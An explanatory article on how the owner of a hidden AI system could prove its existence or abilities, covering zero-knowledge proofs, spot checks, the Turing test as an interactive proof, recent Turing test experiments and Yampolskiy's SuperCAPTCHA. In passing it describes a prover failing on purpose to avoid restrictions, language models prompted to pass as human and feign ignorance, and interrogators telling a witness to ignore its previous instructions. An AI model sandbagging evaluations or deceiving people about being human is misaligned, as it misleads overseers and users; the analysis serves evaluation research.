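# Verifying that an AI system exists or has given capabilities without disclosing it

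## What it means to prove something about a hidden system

The owner of an AI system may want to convince other people that the system exists, or that it can do some particular thing, without handing it over. A model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The design may also be a trade secret, and some outputs, such as working attacks on software, may be too dangerous to publish. But investors, customers, governments and rival laboratories have little reason to take the owner's word. Cryptographers have studied such problems since the 1980s, and their terms apply here. The prover is the party that makes the claim and holds the secret, and the verifier is the party that wants to be convinced. The hidden system is whatever the verifier may not look inside.

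Yung (1990), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Computational Power*, described an early version of the dispute that did not involve AI. In Yung's hypothetical example, the US National Security Agency announces an efficient algorithm for factoring large numbers, which would break widely used codes. Other cryptologists demand to see the algorithm, but the agency refuses because it is top secret. Yung proposed that the verifier send numbers to the agency, which would show that it could factor them without revealing its method.

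### Five claims that look alike

Suppose that a company announces an unreleased model that finds security flaws in software, and produces fifty real flaws that nobody had reported before. Readers of the announcement may come away believing any of these:

- Some system can do the task.
- The company has access to such a system.
- The company built the system, or owns it.
- One particular model, fixed in advance, does the task.
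- That model does the task without human help.

The fifty flaws establish that some system can do the task, if a team of good engineers counts as a system. They also suggest that the company has access to such a system, since it must have obtained the flaws somehow. They have almost no bearing on ownership, because the company could have relayed the work to hired experts or another company's model. A prover who runs six models and reports whichever answer looks best has no single model with the claimed ability. If an expert discards ninety outputs out of a hundred, a good part of the skill is the expert's. The claims also can't be ranked so that proving one proves all those below it, since someone who rents a model could truthfully show that one fixed model does the task unaided without owning that model.

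Cryptographers found early on that proving access to a system does not prove ownership of it. Yung's definition covers a prover who has only input-output access to the machine that does the factoring, so passing the test shows only access. *Complete Knowledge* (2023) points out that even when the secret is a short string, such as a password or key, existing proofs of knowledge do not show that the prover has unrestricted use of it. The key might, for example, sit inside a device that signs only certain messages. The paper's remedy needs special-purpose hardware, which suggests that exchanging messages alone can establish little about ownership.

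### Interactive proofs

An ordinary mathematical proof is a text that anyone can check. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) replaced the text with a conversation between a prover and a verifier. The prover may have any amount of computing power. The verifier has limited time but may toss coins and keep the results secret, and it accepts or rejects at the end.

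One of their examples concerns squares in remainder arithmetic. A number y is a square modulo x if some z² leaves the same remainder as y on division by x. The prover can show that such a z exists by producing it, but showing that none exists is harder. The verifier picks n random numbers that share no factor with x and squares them. It tosses a coin for each square and, on tails, multiplies the square by y. It then sends the list to the prover, who has to say which entries are squares. If y is not a square, the multiplied entries are not squares either, and a prover with enough computing power can sort the list without error. If y is a square, every entry is a square, so the list doesn't reveal the coin tosses. The prover then has to guess them, and gets all n right with probability 2^(−n).

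An interactive proof must meet two conditions, which Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson call completeness and soundness in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*. The notation |x| means the length of the statement x.

- **Completeness:** if x is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − |x|^(−c), for every constant c once x is long enough.
- **Soundness:** if x is false, the verifier rejects with at least that probability, whatever the prover does.

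The words "whatever the prover does" matter most for hidden systems, because they mean the verifier does not need to know or trust the program the prover runs. As Goldwasser and colleagues put it, the verifier has to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses.

The protocol for squares still leaks information. A dishonest verifier could put 42 first in the list and learn from the reply whether 42 is a square modulo x, which nobody knows how to work out quickly when x is large and its factors are unknown. Most question-and-answer tests of AI systems leak in the same way, because the verifier chooses the questions and each reply gives it a sample of the system's work.

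A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. Formally, for every efficient strategy a verifier might follow, honest or not, there must be an efficient program, called a simulator, that never talks to the prover but produces conversations that no efficient test can distinguish from real ones. The verifier could have run the simulator itself, so it learns nothing else from talking to the prover.

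### Commitments and hashes

Many protocols need the prover to fix something now and show it later, which a commitment makes possible. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) write a commitment as com = Commit(m; ρ), where m is the message and ρ is a random string. The prover publishes com. The scheme is hiding if com reveals nothing about m, and binding if nobody can feasibly open the same com to two different messages.

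In practice com is often a hash. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and nobody knows how to find two files that produce the same string. The prover hashes the message together with the random string ρ and publishes the result. Later it releases both the message and ρ, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Including ρ prevents a verifier from discovering the message early by hashing each of, say, a few thousand plausible sentences and looking for a match.

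A commitment binds the prover to a secret and, if the prover publishes it, shows that the secret existed by then. It isn't evidence that the secret is any good, because the hash of a useless file looks just like the hash of a working model. It is useful because it ties later evidence to one object. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurance company that uses a secret model to decide claims. An auditor approves the model, and customers then want to know that the company has not swapped in another. If the company committed to the approved model, it can attach to each decision a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced it. These proofs directly address whether the same model made every decision, which the decisions alone don't show.

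### Blum's protocol, step by step

*How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1987) gives what is probably the easiest complete zero-knowledge proof to follow. It concerns a graph, a set of points (nodes), some of them joined by lines (edges). A Hamilton cycle is a closed route along the edges that visits every node exactly once. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but finding one in a large graph is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible in general. Both parties have the graph G, with n nodes. The prover claims to know a Hamilton cycle in G but does not want to reveal it. Each round goes as follows.

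1. The prover shuffles the nodes and puts one in each of n boxes, so that all n! arrangements are equally likely. For every pair of node boxes it prepares a further box, which holds a 1 if an edge joins those two nodes in G and a 0 if not. It locks all n + n(n−1)/2 boxes (5,050 of them for a graph of 100 nodes) and gives them to the verifier.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and asks either for the graph or for the cycle.
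3. If the request is for the graph, the prover unlocks everything, and the verifier checks that the contents are G under a shuffle. If the request is for the cycle, the prover unlocks only the n pair boxes along its cycle. The verifier checks that each holds a 1 and that together they form one closed loop.

The next round starts with a new shuffle and new locks. On paper or over a network, a commitment replaces each locked box.

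A prover who knows no cycle in G can prepare for either request but not both. If it locks up a true copy of G, it cannot open a cycle. If it locks up some other graph in which it has drawn a cycle, it fails when the verifier asks to see everything. The boxes are locked before the request comes, so the prover has to guess the coin toss, and it passes a round with probability at most 1/2. Its chance of passing k rounds is at most 1/2^k, which for 20 rounds is 1 in 1,048,576.

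An honest prover reveals nothing about the cycle. If the verifier asks for the graph, it sees a random shuffle of G, which it could have made itself. If it asks for the cycle, it sees a loop through n boxes, but the node boxes stay shut, so any loop is as likely as any other. Blum formalizes this with a simulator, in which the verifier plays both parts. It tosses a coin and locks up either a shuffled G or an arbitrary loop, then chooses which request to make, using any strategy. Half the time it can answer its own request; otherwise it discards the round and starts again. Each round takes two attempts on average.

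Anyone can fake a record of the conversation between prover and verifier, so a verifier who believes the claim cannot use the record to convince anyone who was not there. To convince the public, the prover has to use a non-interactive variant, in which a hash function replaces the verifier's random choices, or find a verifier the public trusts.

The locks also determine which party carries the risk. Blum's result rests on commitments that are statistically binding and computationally hiding (Block, 2026, *CS 594* lecture slides). "Statistically binding" means that even a prover with unlimited computing power has almost no chance of changing what is in a box. "Computationally hiding" means that a verifier with enough computing power could look inside. Soundness is therefore unconditional, but the secret is safe only as long as the encryption holds.

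Blum sketches how to extend the method from Hamilton cycles to any theorem that has a proof in a formal logical system. The verifier learns only that a proof below some stated length exists and that the prover has it. Statements of the form "this committed program, run on these inputs, gives these outputs" can also be proved this way, so in principle the method applies to neural networks, though it requires extra computation.

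### Proving knowledge and proving ability

Blum's protocol shows that the prover knows a Hamilton cycle in the graph, which is stronger than showing that one exists, since the graph may have a cycle the prover has never found. Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, say that a prover knows a secret if an efficient algorithm, the knowledge extractor, can compute the secret by using the prover as a black box. For Blum's protocol, the extractor lets the prover lock the boxes, asks for the graph, rewinds the prover to just before that request, and asks for the cycle. Together, the two answers identify the nodes along the cycle. A real verifier cannot rewind the prover, which is why the secret stays safe. Someone with no knowledge can still pass a single round half the time. Bellare and Goldreich call this chance the knowledge error, and repeating the rounds shrinks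 it.

An AI system's capabilities, however, are rarely a string that fits a statement, so the prover claims an ability instead. *Proving Computational Ability* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) extends the definition to that case. The verifier draws problems at random from a stated distribution D. The prover has the ability if an extractor with access to the prover can solve fresh problems from D in an expected time of at most |x|^c / (p − κ), where p is the probability that the prover passes and κ is the error allowed. The more likely the prover is to pass, the faster the extractor must work. The definition is always relative to D, which Bellare and Goldreich think is inevitable, so success on one kind of question is evidence only about that kind of question.

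Yung's factoring test is an example. In each of k rounds, the verifier picks a random number whose factors it knows and sends it to the prover. The verifier then proves in zero knowledge that it knows the factors, without stating them. This prevents it from sending a number it wants information about. The prover then proves in the same way that it also knows the factors.

### Spot checks

Nobody can test a factoring machine on every number, or a model on every question, so the verifier samples. The arithmetic is short. If a share e of the items is bad and the verifier checks k of them at random, the probability that it misses every bad one is

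(1 − e)^k.

If 1% of the items are bad, 100 checks miss them all 37% of the time, and 300 checks miss them all about 5% of the time. Getting that figure below 1% takes 459 checks, or about 4,600 if only 0.1% of the items are bad. These figures treat the draws as independent; drawing without replacement from a small set does slightly better. The formula holds only if the prover cannot foresee which items the verifier will pick and cannot change its answers afterwards. A commitment prevents the prover from changing its answers. If one item in a million is bad, 5,000 checks miss it more than 99% of the time, which matters if one bad item is enough to do harm.

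Blum's protocol is a spot check with e = 1/2, because the prover splits its proof into two pieces and a cheat has to spoil at least one. In an earlier protocol by Goldreich and colleagues, the prover claims to know how to colour a graph with three colours so that no two neighbours match, and the verifier checks one edge at a time. A false colouring may go wrong at only one edge, so in a graph with 1,000 edges e may be as low as 1/1,000. The verifier then needs nearly 14,000 checks to reach the confidence that Blum's protocol gives in 20.

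### What soundness rests on

The bound of 1/2^k for Blum's protocol with statistically binding commitments follows from probability theory, so no advance in computing will weaken it. Many practical schemes offer a weaker guarantee. They are sound only against provers who cannot break some piece of cryptography, for instance by finding two files with the same hash. That assumption is still precise, and many people have tried to break it.

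Yung's test depends on hardness more directly, because solving the hard problem is itself the evidence. He assumes that a prover without a special machine can factor at most half of the numbers of the chosen size. Such a prover then gets three quarters or more of k numbers right with probability at most e^(−k/16), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. For k = 320, that is about two in a billion. If someone published a fast factoring algorithm, the mathematics of the test would still hold, but a pass would no longer distinguish the agency from anyone else who used the algorithm. Bellare and Goldreich drop the hardness assumption from their definition, so their test certifies the ability whether or not it is rare, and someone else has to judge how much the ability is worth.

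Most tests of AI systems are at the weak end of this range. The verifier sets a challenge task and reasons that only a system of the claimed kind could have done it. In the extreme case the task is AI-complete, meaning that people believe only general, human-level intelligence could solve it. With factoring, the verifier can make the problem far harder for the prover by doubling the length of the numbers, which takes the verifier little extra work. There is no comparable way to adjust the difficulty of writing a good legal brief, and no agreed statement of how hard it is or for whom. Beliefs about what machines cannot do also go out of date. The prover may also have a shortcut. Bellare and Goldreich note that inverting a one-way function takes either enormous computing power or knowledge of a trapdoor, a hidden shortcut. An AI prover's trapdoors include a leaked answer key, a human expert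 and someone else's model. A pass shows that the prover had either the ability or one of these shortcuts, so the verifier has to rule out the shortcuts by other means.

### Why a failure proves so little

Goldreich and colleagues remark that the conditions for accepting and rejecting are not symmetric, so an interactive proof for a claim does not supply one for its negation. If the claim is false, the prover does not have to convince the verifier that it is false.

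A prover who knows a Hamilton cycle can fail on purpose by filling the boxes with rubbish, and the verifier can't distinguish it from a prover who knows nothing. A prover who doesn't know a cycle can't reliably pass. A pass therefore sets a lower bound on what the prover can do with whatever help it had, up to the stated chance of luck. A failure sets no upper bound, because the system may lack the ability, the questions may have suited it badly, or the prover may be holding back, as an owner might if they expect a strong result to bring restrictions. Completeness doesn't change this, since it covers only provers who follow the protocol. Asking more questions also helps little, because a prover who means to fail can keep failing.

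A prover can sometimes prove that something is absent. The protocol for squares shows that y has no square root modulo x by relying on a consequence the verifier can test, which is that the prover can sort the list. To show in the same way that a model lacks an ability, a prover would need a checkable fact that is incompatible with the model having it. That fact would have to cover every input and every way of asking the question, which a finite list of wrong answers cannot do.

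## The Turing test read as an interactive proof

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of machines that doesn't require access to their internal workings. He wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think with one that people could settle by experiment. He began with a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman, both out of sight, and the man pretends to be the woman. In the Turing test, a machine takes over the man's role.

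1. The interrogator sends written questions to two hidden witnesses, one a person and the other a machine.
2. Both witnesses answer, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the person.
3. When the time is up, the interrogator says which witness is the person.
4. Other interrogators repeat the game. The machine passes if they do no better than chance at picking out the person.

Turing also predicted that, by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast, not a pass mark.

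In a Turing test, the interrogator is the verifier and the machine is the prover. In Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's protocol for squares, the verifier checks the prover's answers against its own coin tosses. The interrogator has nothing comparable to check answers against and has to rely on judgement. The machine passes when interrogators make mistakes, so the result depends on how skilled they are.

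### Bradford and Wollowski's formalization

*A Formalization of the Turing Test* (Bradford and Wollowski, 1994) asked how well such a test could expose a machine if the interrogator drew on complexity theory, which sorts problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time is at most some fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE contains those it can solve with polynomial memory, however long that takes. NEXPTIME contains PSPACE and includes problems whose solutions can be exponentially long, too long for anyone to read in full.

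They built on two theorems about interactive proofs. Adi Shamir had shown that one prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true statement in PSPACE, and of nothing beyond it. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund had shown that two such provers who cannot communicate with each other can convince the verifier of any true statement in NEXPTIME, because the verifier can check each prover's answers against the other's.

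Bradford and Wollowski split the interrogator into a questioner with unlimited computing power and a judge limited to polynomial time. They assumed that the human witness also has unlimited power and that the machine can solve only problems in P. The questioner and the human can then serve as two powerful provers, which lets the judge verify statements in NEXPTIME. With the machine as witness, only the questioner is powerful, and the judge can verify only statements in PSPACE. If the two classes differ, which nobody has proved, the judge can choose problems that expose the machine, with a chance of error that shrinks exponentially with the length of the exchange. Their main theorem is that if the formalized test cannot tell humans from computers, then the problems that humans can solve in conversation are exactly those in PSPACE, or PSPACE equals NEXPTIME, or both.

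The theorem is conditional, and Bradford and Wollowski do not claim that the Turing test actually separates people from machines. The result depends mainly on the assumption that people have unlimited computing power, for which there is no evidence. The machine loses because the model makes it the weaker party. Complexity classes also describe how the computing resources a problem requires grow with its size in the worst case, while a conversation of a few minutes has room only for small problems. The theorem also does not address what the owner of a hidden system needs to know, which is what it shows if the machine passes.

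### Block's lookup table

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) tried to answer an objection that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1981 and that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched in 1956. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything an interrogator could say at any point in any conversation of up to an hour. The machine only looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would pass any Turing test of up to an hour, yet in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

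The objection works even against a careful version of Turing's idea. A monkey at a typewriter could pass the test once by luck, so a defender might require a general capacity to reply sensibly to whatever the interrogator says. Aunt Bertha's machine has that capacity, at least for an hour. Block considered also requiring that the machine avoid an exponential explosion, which would exclude Aunt Bertha's machine because of the size of its table. He concluded that a test of outward behaviour could not check this condition, because it concerns how the machine works inside, but Shieber argues that such a test can.

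### Shieber's calculation

Shieber uses Shannon's estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character, or five bits per word. On that estimate, the number of plausible texts doubles with each added character. A table covering all questioning up to n characters therefore needs on the order of 2^n entries, which is about a thousand for 10 characters and about 10^30 for 100. Shieber then asks how large a table the universe could hold.

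- He takes the smallest region that could store one bit to be about 10^(−35) metres across, the Planck scale. That allows 10^105 bits per cubic metre.
- He puts the volume of the universe that could affect any one place at no more than (15 × 10^9)^3 cubic light years, or about 10^79 cubic metres.
- Multiplying the two gives 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200.
- The base-2 logarithm of 10^200 is about 670 (more exactly 664), so a table that size runs out after about 670 characters, or 140 words.
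- At a speaking rate of 200 words a minute, 140 words take less than a minute.

The storage limit alone does not settle the matter, because a machine that happened to hold good replies to the questions actually asked would need very little memory. Shieber therefore has to get from the sample to the whole space of possible questions. He supposes that the verifier draws k question sequences at random from that space. Let t_l be the share of the space that a machine must handle sensibly to count as having a general capacity, and t_s the higher share of the sample that it must handle to pass. The probability that a machine without the capacity passes is less than

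e^(−ck), where c = (t_s − t_l)² / (2(1 − t_l)).

With t_l = 1/2 and t_s = 3/4, this is e^(−k/16), the same bound as in Yung's factoring test. It is about 1 in 500 for k = 100 and about 1 in 10^27 for k = 1,000. Shieber reports 1 in 10^10 for k = 300, but his formula gives about 1 in 140 million; reaching 1 in 10^10 takes 369 rounds. The same error appears in his shorter *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), and it doesn't affect the argument.

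Together, the two halves imply that a machine that passes k rounds of at least a minute each almost certainly has a general capacity for sensible conversation, and that this capacity cannot come from a memorized table. Shieber adds the premise that anything with such a capacity is intelligent. Passing is then a statistical proof of intelligence, with a chance of error that falls exponentially in k. He calls interactive proofs the right metaphor or analogy for what the Turing test provides, but does not claim that the test is an interactive proof in the mathematical sense.

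### Objections to the bound

Block had argued that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, so his table could fit in a space the size of a human head. Shieber replies that the holographic principle, from quantum gravity research, limits the information in a region by its surface area, whatever the matter inside is like. This limit lowers Shieber's estimate of the universe's capacity to about 10^120 bits. Errors in such estimates matter little, because the length of conversation the table can cover grows only with the logarithm of its capacity. If the true capacity were 10^1200 bits, a thousand orders of magnitude above the figure Shieber uses, the table would run out after about 4,000 characters, or 800 words, which take less than five minutes to say.

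Shieber says the threshold for general capacity need not be 50% of all possible conversations, which some may find too low. Any other threshold would work as long as people exceed it by some margin, though a smaller margin requires more rounds.

The assumption that questions are drawn at random is harder to defend, because no interrogator samples uniformly from everything that anyone could say. Shieber notes that a judge who adapts each question to the previous answers could in theory expose an impostor faster than random sampling would, which is true of a skilled and hostile judge. But a judge who makes small talk, such as asking how the witness's day is going, samples a small part of the possible conversations, and Bellare and Goldreich's definition of ability implies that success there is evidence only about that part.

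The timing is also somewhat optimistic. The table fixes the machine's replies, so only the interrogator's words create new branches. The interrogator therefore has to supply all 140 words, which take three and a half minutes to type at 40 words a minute.

### Compact programs that are not intelligent

If the bound holds, it excludes memorization, but many small programs are not intelligent. A calculator can add any two ten-digit numbers, which makes about 10^20 different questions, without storing any of the answers. Shieber could reply that addition is one narrow topic, whereas a Turing test allows any topic. But the size of the universe has no bearing on whether a compact program that can handle every topic must be intelligent. Shieber assumes in his second premise that such a program must be. He acknowledges that he has answered only Block's argument and that some other argument against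 the test might succeed.

A modern language model is too small to be a lookup table of whole conversations. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they come to about 6.5 × 10^12 bits, and a table of that size could only cover conversations of up to about 43 characters. The model clearly does something other than look up whole conversations, and the dispute is over whether this amounts to intelligence. The larger bound, based on the size of the universe, is useful when the verifier knows nothing about the system, including its size.

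Shieber himself supplies a compact, unintelligent program, six lines long, that passes. It takes part in two Turing tests at once and forwards each judge's messages to the other, so both judges are talking to a person. Block had described the same trick in chess, where a player faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Shieber concludes that two simultaneous tests may provide no evidence. He draws a similar lesson about demonstrations that a company stages. If the questioner secretly keeps to topics that the program handles well, the transcript looks convincing to anyone who doesn't know about the arrangement.

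### Ability relative to an evaluator

Shieber's formula assumes that the verifier can always tell a sensible reply from a bad one. *Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023) drops that assumption and argues that a model is only ever intelligent relative to some class of evaluators. The idea comes from pseudorandomness. A coin toss is random enough for someone watching with the naked eye, but not for someone whose sensors and computer can predict how the coin will land.

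In their definition, a capability μ is a distribution of questions and acceptable answers. An evaluator e may question a model g for several rounds, choosing each question in the light of earlier answers, and finally accepts or rejects it. How well e can tell the model from the real capability is

|Pr[e accepts g] − Pr[e accepts μ]|.

If this difference is at most ε, the evaluator cannot ε-distinguish the two. The full definition also covers learning, with one procedure that trains a model on samples of the capability and another that trains an evaluator on separate samples. The first procedure is pseudointelligent, relative to a class of capabilities and a class of evaluators, if for each capability, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained evaluator cannot ε-distinguish the trained model from the capability.

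The definition implies that passing against one class of evaluators doesn't show that a model would pass against a stronger class. Developers who spend more on a model should therefore spend more on the evaluator. Murty and colleagues also hold that an evaluator derived directly from the trained model cannot support a claim of intelligence. They prove no bounds on how many samples or questions a verifier would need to catch a model of a given size, so their framework has no counterpart to Shieber's 670 characters.

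### The experiments of 2025 and 2026

By 2025 researchers could run the test on systems that had a real chance of passing. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; first released in 2025) reports a study of 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side, had up to five minutes, and then said which witness was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

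The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. All the language models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with information about the game and recent news. In the "persona" condition, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were also told to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

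| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if the rate at which interrogators judge it to be human is not significantly below 50%. With the persona, both models passed in both groups. Without it, both failed with the undergraduates but passed with the Prolific participants. The undergraduates asked more logic and mathematics questions, and nearly every strategy worked better for them. The same model with nearly the same instructions therefore passed or failed depending on who questioned it, as the definition of pseudointelligence would suggest.

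By that definition, GPT-4.5 with the persona is distinguishable from a person. If interrogators accept the machine as human 73% of the time and the actual human 27% of the time, the acceptance rates differ by 0.46. A judge who noticed this pattern could reverse every verdict and identify the machine correctly 73% of the time.

The pass criterion is also easier to meet with a small sample, since a small study can fail to find a difference that exists. Jones and Bergen guarded against this by including ELIZA, which interrogators in both groups detected reliably. They also ran a 15-minute version with 205 new participants and 396 games, using LLaMa and the newer GPT-5. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, models passed as human in these longer conversations too.

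In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran the test in Finnish and predicted that the model, ChatGPT 5.2, would fail. They described the experiment to the model and asked it to write the prompt, instead of writing a persona themselves. Judges' final verdicts in 36 games were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. That is close to chance, but with so few games the result is also compatible with judges being right nearly two-thirds of the time.

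In 23 exchanges the judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but they were right in only two. They didn't know that the model had learned to write colloquially. In earlier imitation games between groups of people, style of language had been the most reliable clue.

Machines do not pass every version of the test. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and AI agents held timed group discussions, and the human participants could identify the agents with high confidence. The agents' messages were on average more than three times as long as the humans', which is an easy clue. Segersven and Henttonen had removed that clue by telling the model how long the human's answer was. *Who are you?* describes an earlier game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot and recognized the bots 60% of the time.

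### Whether a pass proves general intelligence

The experiments did not sample conversation as Shieber's argument requires, so they don't establish that GPT-4.5 is intelligent, even for someone who accepts both of his premises. The median five-minute game had eight messages. An interrogator who wrote four of them would have needed to average 35 words per message to reach Shieber's 140. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited the witness's style of language as the reason for their verdicts. Few tried the approaches associated with the most accurate verdicts, such as typing nonsense or telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions.

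The scores also do not track ability. Adding a persona paragraph about slang and shyness doubled the rate at which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human, from 36% to 73%, without changing the model's weights. GPT-4o, which can write programs and translate between languages, did no better than ELIZA. A model that knows too much gives itself away, so it has to feign ignorance to pass. Jones and Bergen therefore read the test as a measure of whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. That ability is real, and worrying if people use it for fraud, but it does not establish general intelligence.

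Part of the ability also came from the people who wrote the persona. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so. The Finnish result weakens this point because the model in that study wrote its own persona when asked.

In all these experiments the researchers ran the machines themselves, so they knew that no person was typing the machines' replies. A verifier who questions a hidden system through its owner cannot be sure of this.

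## SuperCAPTCHA: proving access to a general AI by the volume of its work

The owner of a hidden system can cheat in a Turing test by having a person type the replies. In *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs of Access* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed to rule this out with a test he called a SuperCAPTCHA. The verifier would set so much work, with so little time to do it, that everyone on Earth working together could not finish. A CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart") is a puzzle, such as a distorted word to retype, that websites use to keep out automated programs.

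### The inventor and the test

Yampolskiy expected a government agency or a large company to build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with human-level intelligence, but he thought a single inventor or a small team in a garage might get there first. He valued such a discovery at trillions of dollars and worried about the inventor's safety. Security agencies, companies, foreign governments and rival scientists might try to steal the system, or restrict the inventor's freedom to prevent leaks. He assumed that the inventor could hide the system by encrypting it, disguising its code and staying anonymous, but would still want credit for building it.

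The test needs an AI-complete problem, which by assumption only a person or a machine with human-level intelligence can solve. Yampolskiy suggests describing and explaining a random image, writing a book as good as a human author's, or writing a program that simulates human intelligence.

1. The verifier assembles a very large number of instances of the problem.
2. The prover answers all of them within a deadline that humanity as a whole could not meet.
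3. Human graders pick pieces of the solution at random and compare them with what a person would have produced.
4. Each piece that holds up gives the public more reason to believe the claim.

Only people or a human-level machine could have solved the problems, and people did not have time, so the prover must have access to such a machine. An ordinary CAPTCHA rules out the machine instead. If no program can solve the puzzle, a visitor who solves it must be a person.

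Yampolskiy gives two examples of a large enough test. In one, the work would take people 50 billion hours and the prover finishes it in one hour. In the other, the prover labels and describes 100 billion random images in two minutes.

### Whether people could have done the work

Yampolskiy uses the world's population, which he puts at 7 billion, as a generous estimate of the number of possible solvers. In one hour, they can do at most 7 billion hours of work, about a seventh of what the first example requires.

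It is less clear that people would fail the image test. Each person would have to describe about 14 images in two minutes, or one every 8 seconds or so. At 40 words a minute, that is time to type five or six words, enough for a label but not for a detailed description. If a proper description takes one minute, humanity could finish 14 billion before the deadline, again about a seventh of the total. The test therefore excludes people only if the graders insist on full descriptions. Yampolskiy also gives a general rule that there should be ten times as many solved instances as possible human solvers. This rule omits the deadline, which matters because people could easily describe 14 images each if they had a week.

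However, an honest inventor would have trouble passing. At 100 kilobytes per image, 100 billion images come to 10 petabytes, and receiving them in two minutes requires a data rate of about 83 terabytes a second. A connection of 10 gigabits a second would need about three months. The traffic would also draw attention to someone who is trying to hide. The verifier could instead deliver the images on encrypted disks and publish the key when the clock starts, but the inventor would still have to process 833 million images a second, which would take 833 million computers if each handled one image a second. Yampolskiy assumes that any AI software can run on ever faster hardware until it outpaces people by whatever factor the test requires, but no inventor working from a garage has such hardware. The test therefore lacks completeness, since a prover with a true claim can fail it.

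A much smaller test would do, because no prover can secretly hire the whole world. If the verifier is confident that the prover can call on at most 10,000 people, who could describe 20,000 images in two minutes, a test of 200,000 images leaves a tenfold margin. That test would involve 20 gigabytes of data and, at one second per image, about 1,700 computers. The verifier could shrink it further by sending the images one at a time and allowing two seconds for each. A person needs about a minute to write a hundred-word description, so hiring more people wouldn't help. A few hundred images would then be enough to rule out people writing the descriptions.

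Random sampling works well for catching a prover who relies on human labour. If all of humanity could properly describe only 14% of the images, the probability that ten randomly chosen descriptions are all good would be about 3 in a billion. By the spot-check formula, 300 random checks have only about a 5% chance of missing even a 1% error rate, which in a set of 100 billion means a billion bad descriptions. The graders should not demand perfection, because people make mistakes too, and a system that errs 1% of the time would usually produce at least one bad description among 300. Yampolskiy has the graders compare the system with human users, which avoids this problem if they compare error rates.

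With some changes, the test can show that people did not do the work, but it is harder to show that only a general intelligence could have done it.

### Hard AI problems

The idea of basing a security test on what machines cannot do goes back to the theory of CAPTCHAs. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues tried to make it precise in *CAPTCHA* (2003). They define an AI problem as a triple (S, D, f), where S is a set of instances, D a probability distribution over them, and f the function that gives the correct answers. Some fraction of people must be able to answer a random instance correctly with probability greater than δ. A program solves the problem if it answers a random instance correctly with probability at least δ and takes at most time τ on any instance. The problem is hard if no current program solves it and the AI community agrees that such a program is difficult to find.

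A test is a CAPTCHA if most people pass it and if any program that often passes it could serve as a component in a program that solves a hard AI problem. One of their constructions shows what this involves. The verifier tosses a coin. On heads it shows the prover an image next to a distorted copy of the same image, and on tails it shows an image next to a distorted copy of a different one. The prover says whether the two match. Now suppose that a program passes this test with probability η, and that someone has a distorted picture and wants to find the original in a collection of N images. They can have the program compare the picture with every image in the collection, keep those it calls a match, and choose one of them at random. Von Ahn and colleagues prove that this finds the original with probability at least

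η / (1 + 2N(1 − η)).

For a collection of 1,000 images, a program that passes 99.9% of the time would find the original at least a third of the time, whereas a random guess would find it once in a thousand tries.

This theorem shows that passing the test is at least as hard as solving another problem, but not that the other problem is hard. Von Ahn and colleagues say that nobody can prove that no program can pass a test that people can pass, because on a mechanistic view the human brain is such a program. They rely instead on the community's agreement that the problem is hard, and acknowledge that many AI researchers expect all hard AI problems to be solved eventually.

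If programs sometimes pass a test, the verifier can compensate by repeating it, as Blum's protocol does for lucky guesses. Enough repetitions make any gap between people and programs as wide as the verifier likes, but the method fails once programs do as well as people.

The SuperCAPTCHA departs from this theory by relying on human graders. Von Ahn and colleagues require an automated way to produce instances together with their answers, so that a program can grade the test. Yampolskiy needed human graders because no program could reliably grade image descriptions in 2012. He still asks for an efficient verification algorithm, but his paper does not say how the graders' judgement would meet that condition.

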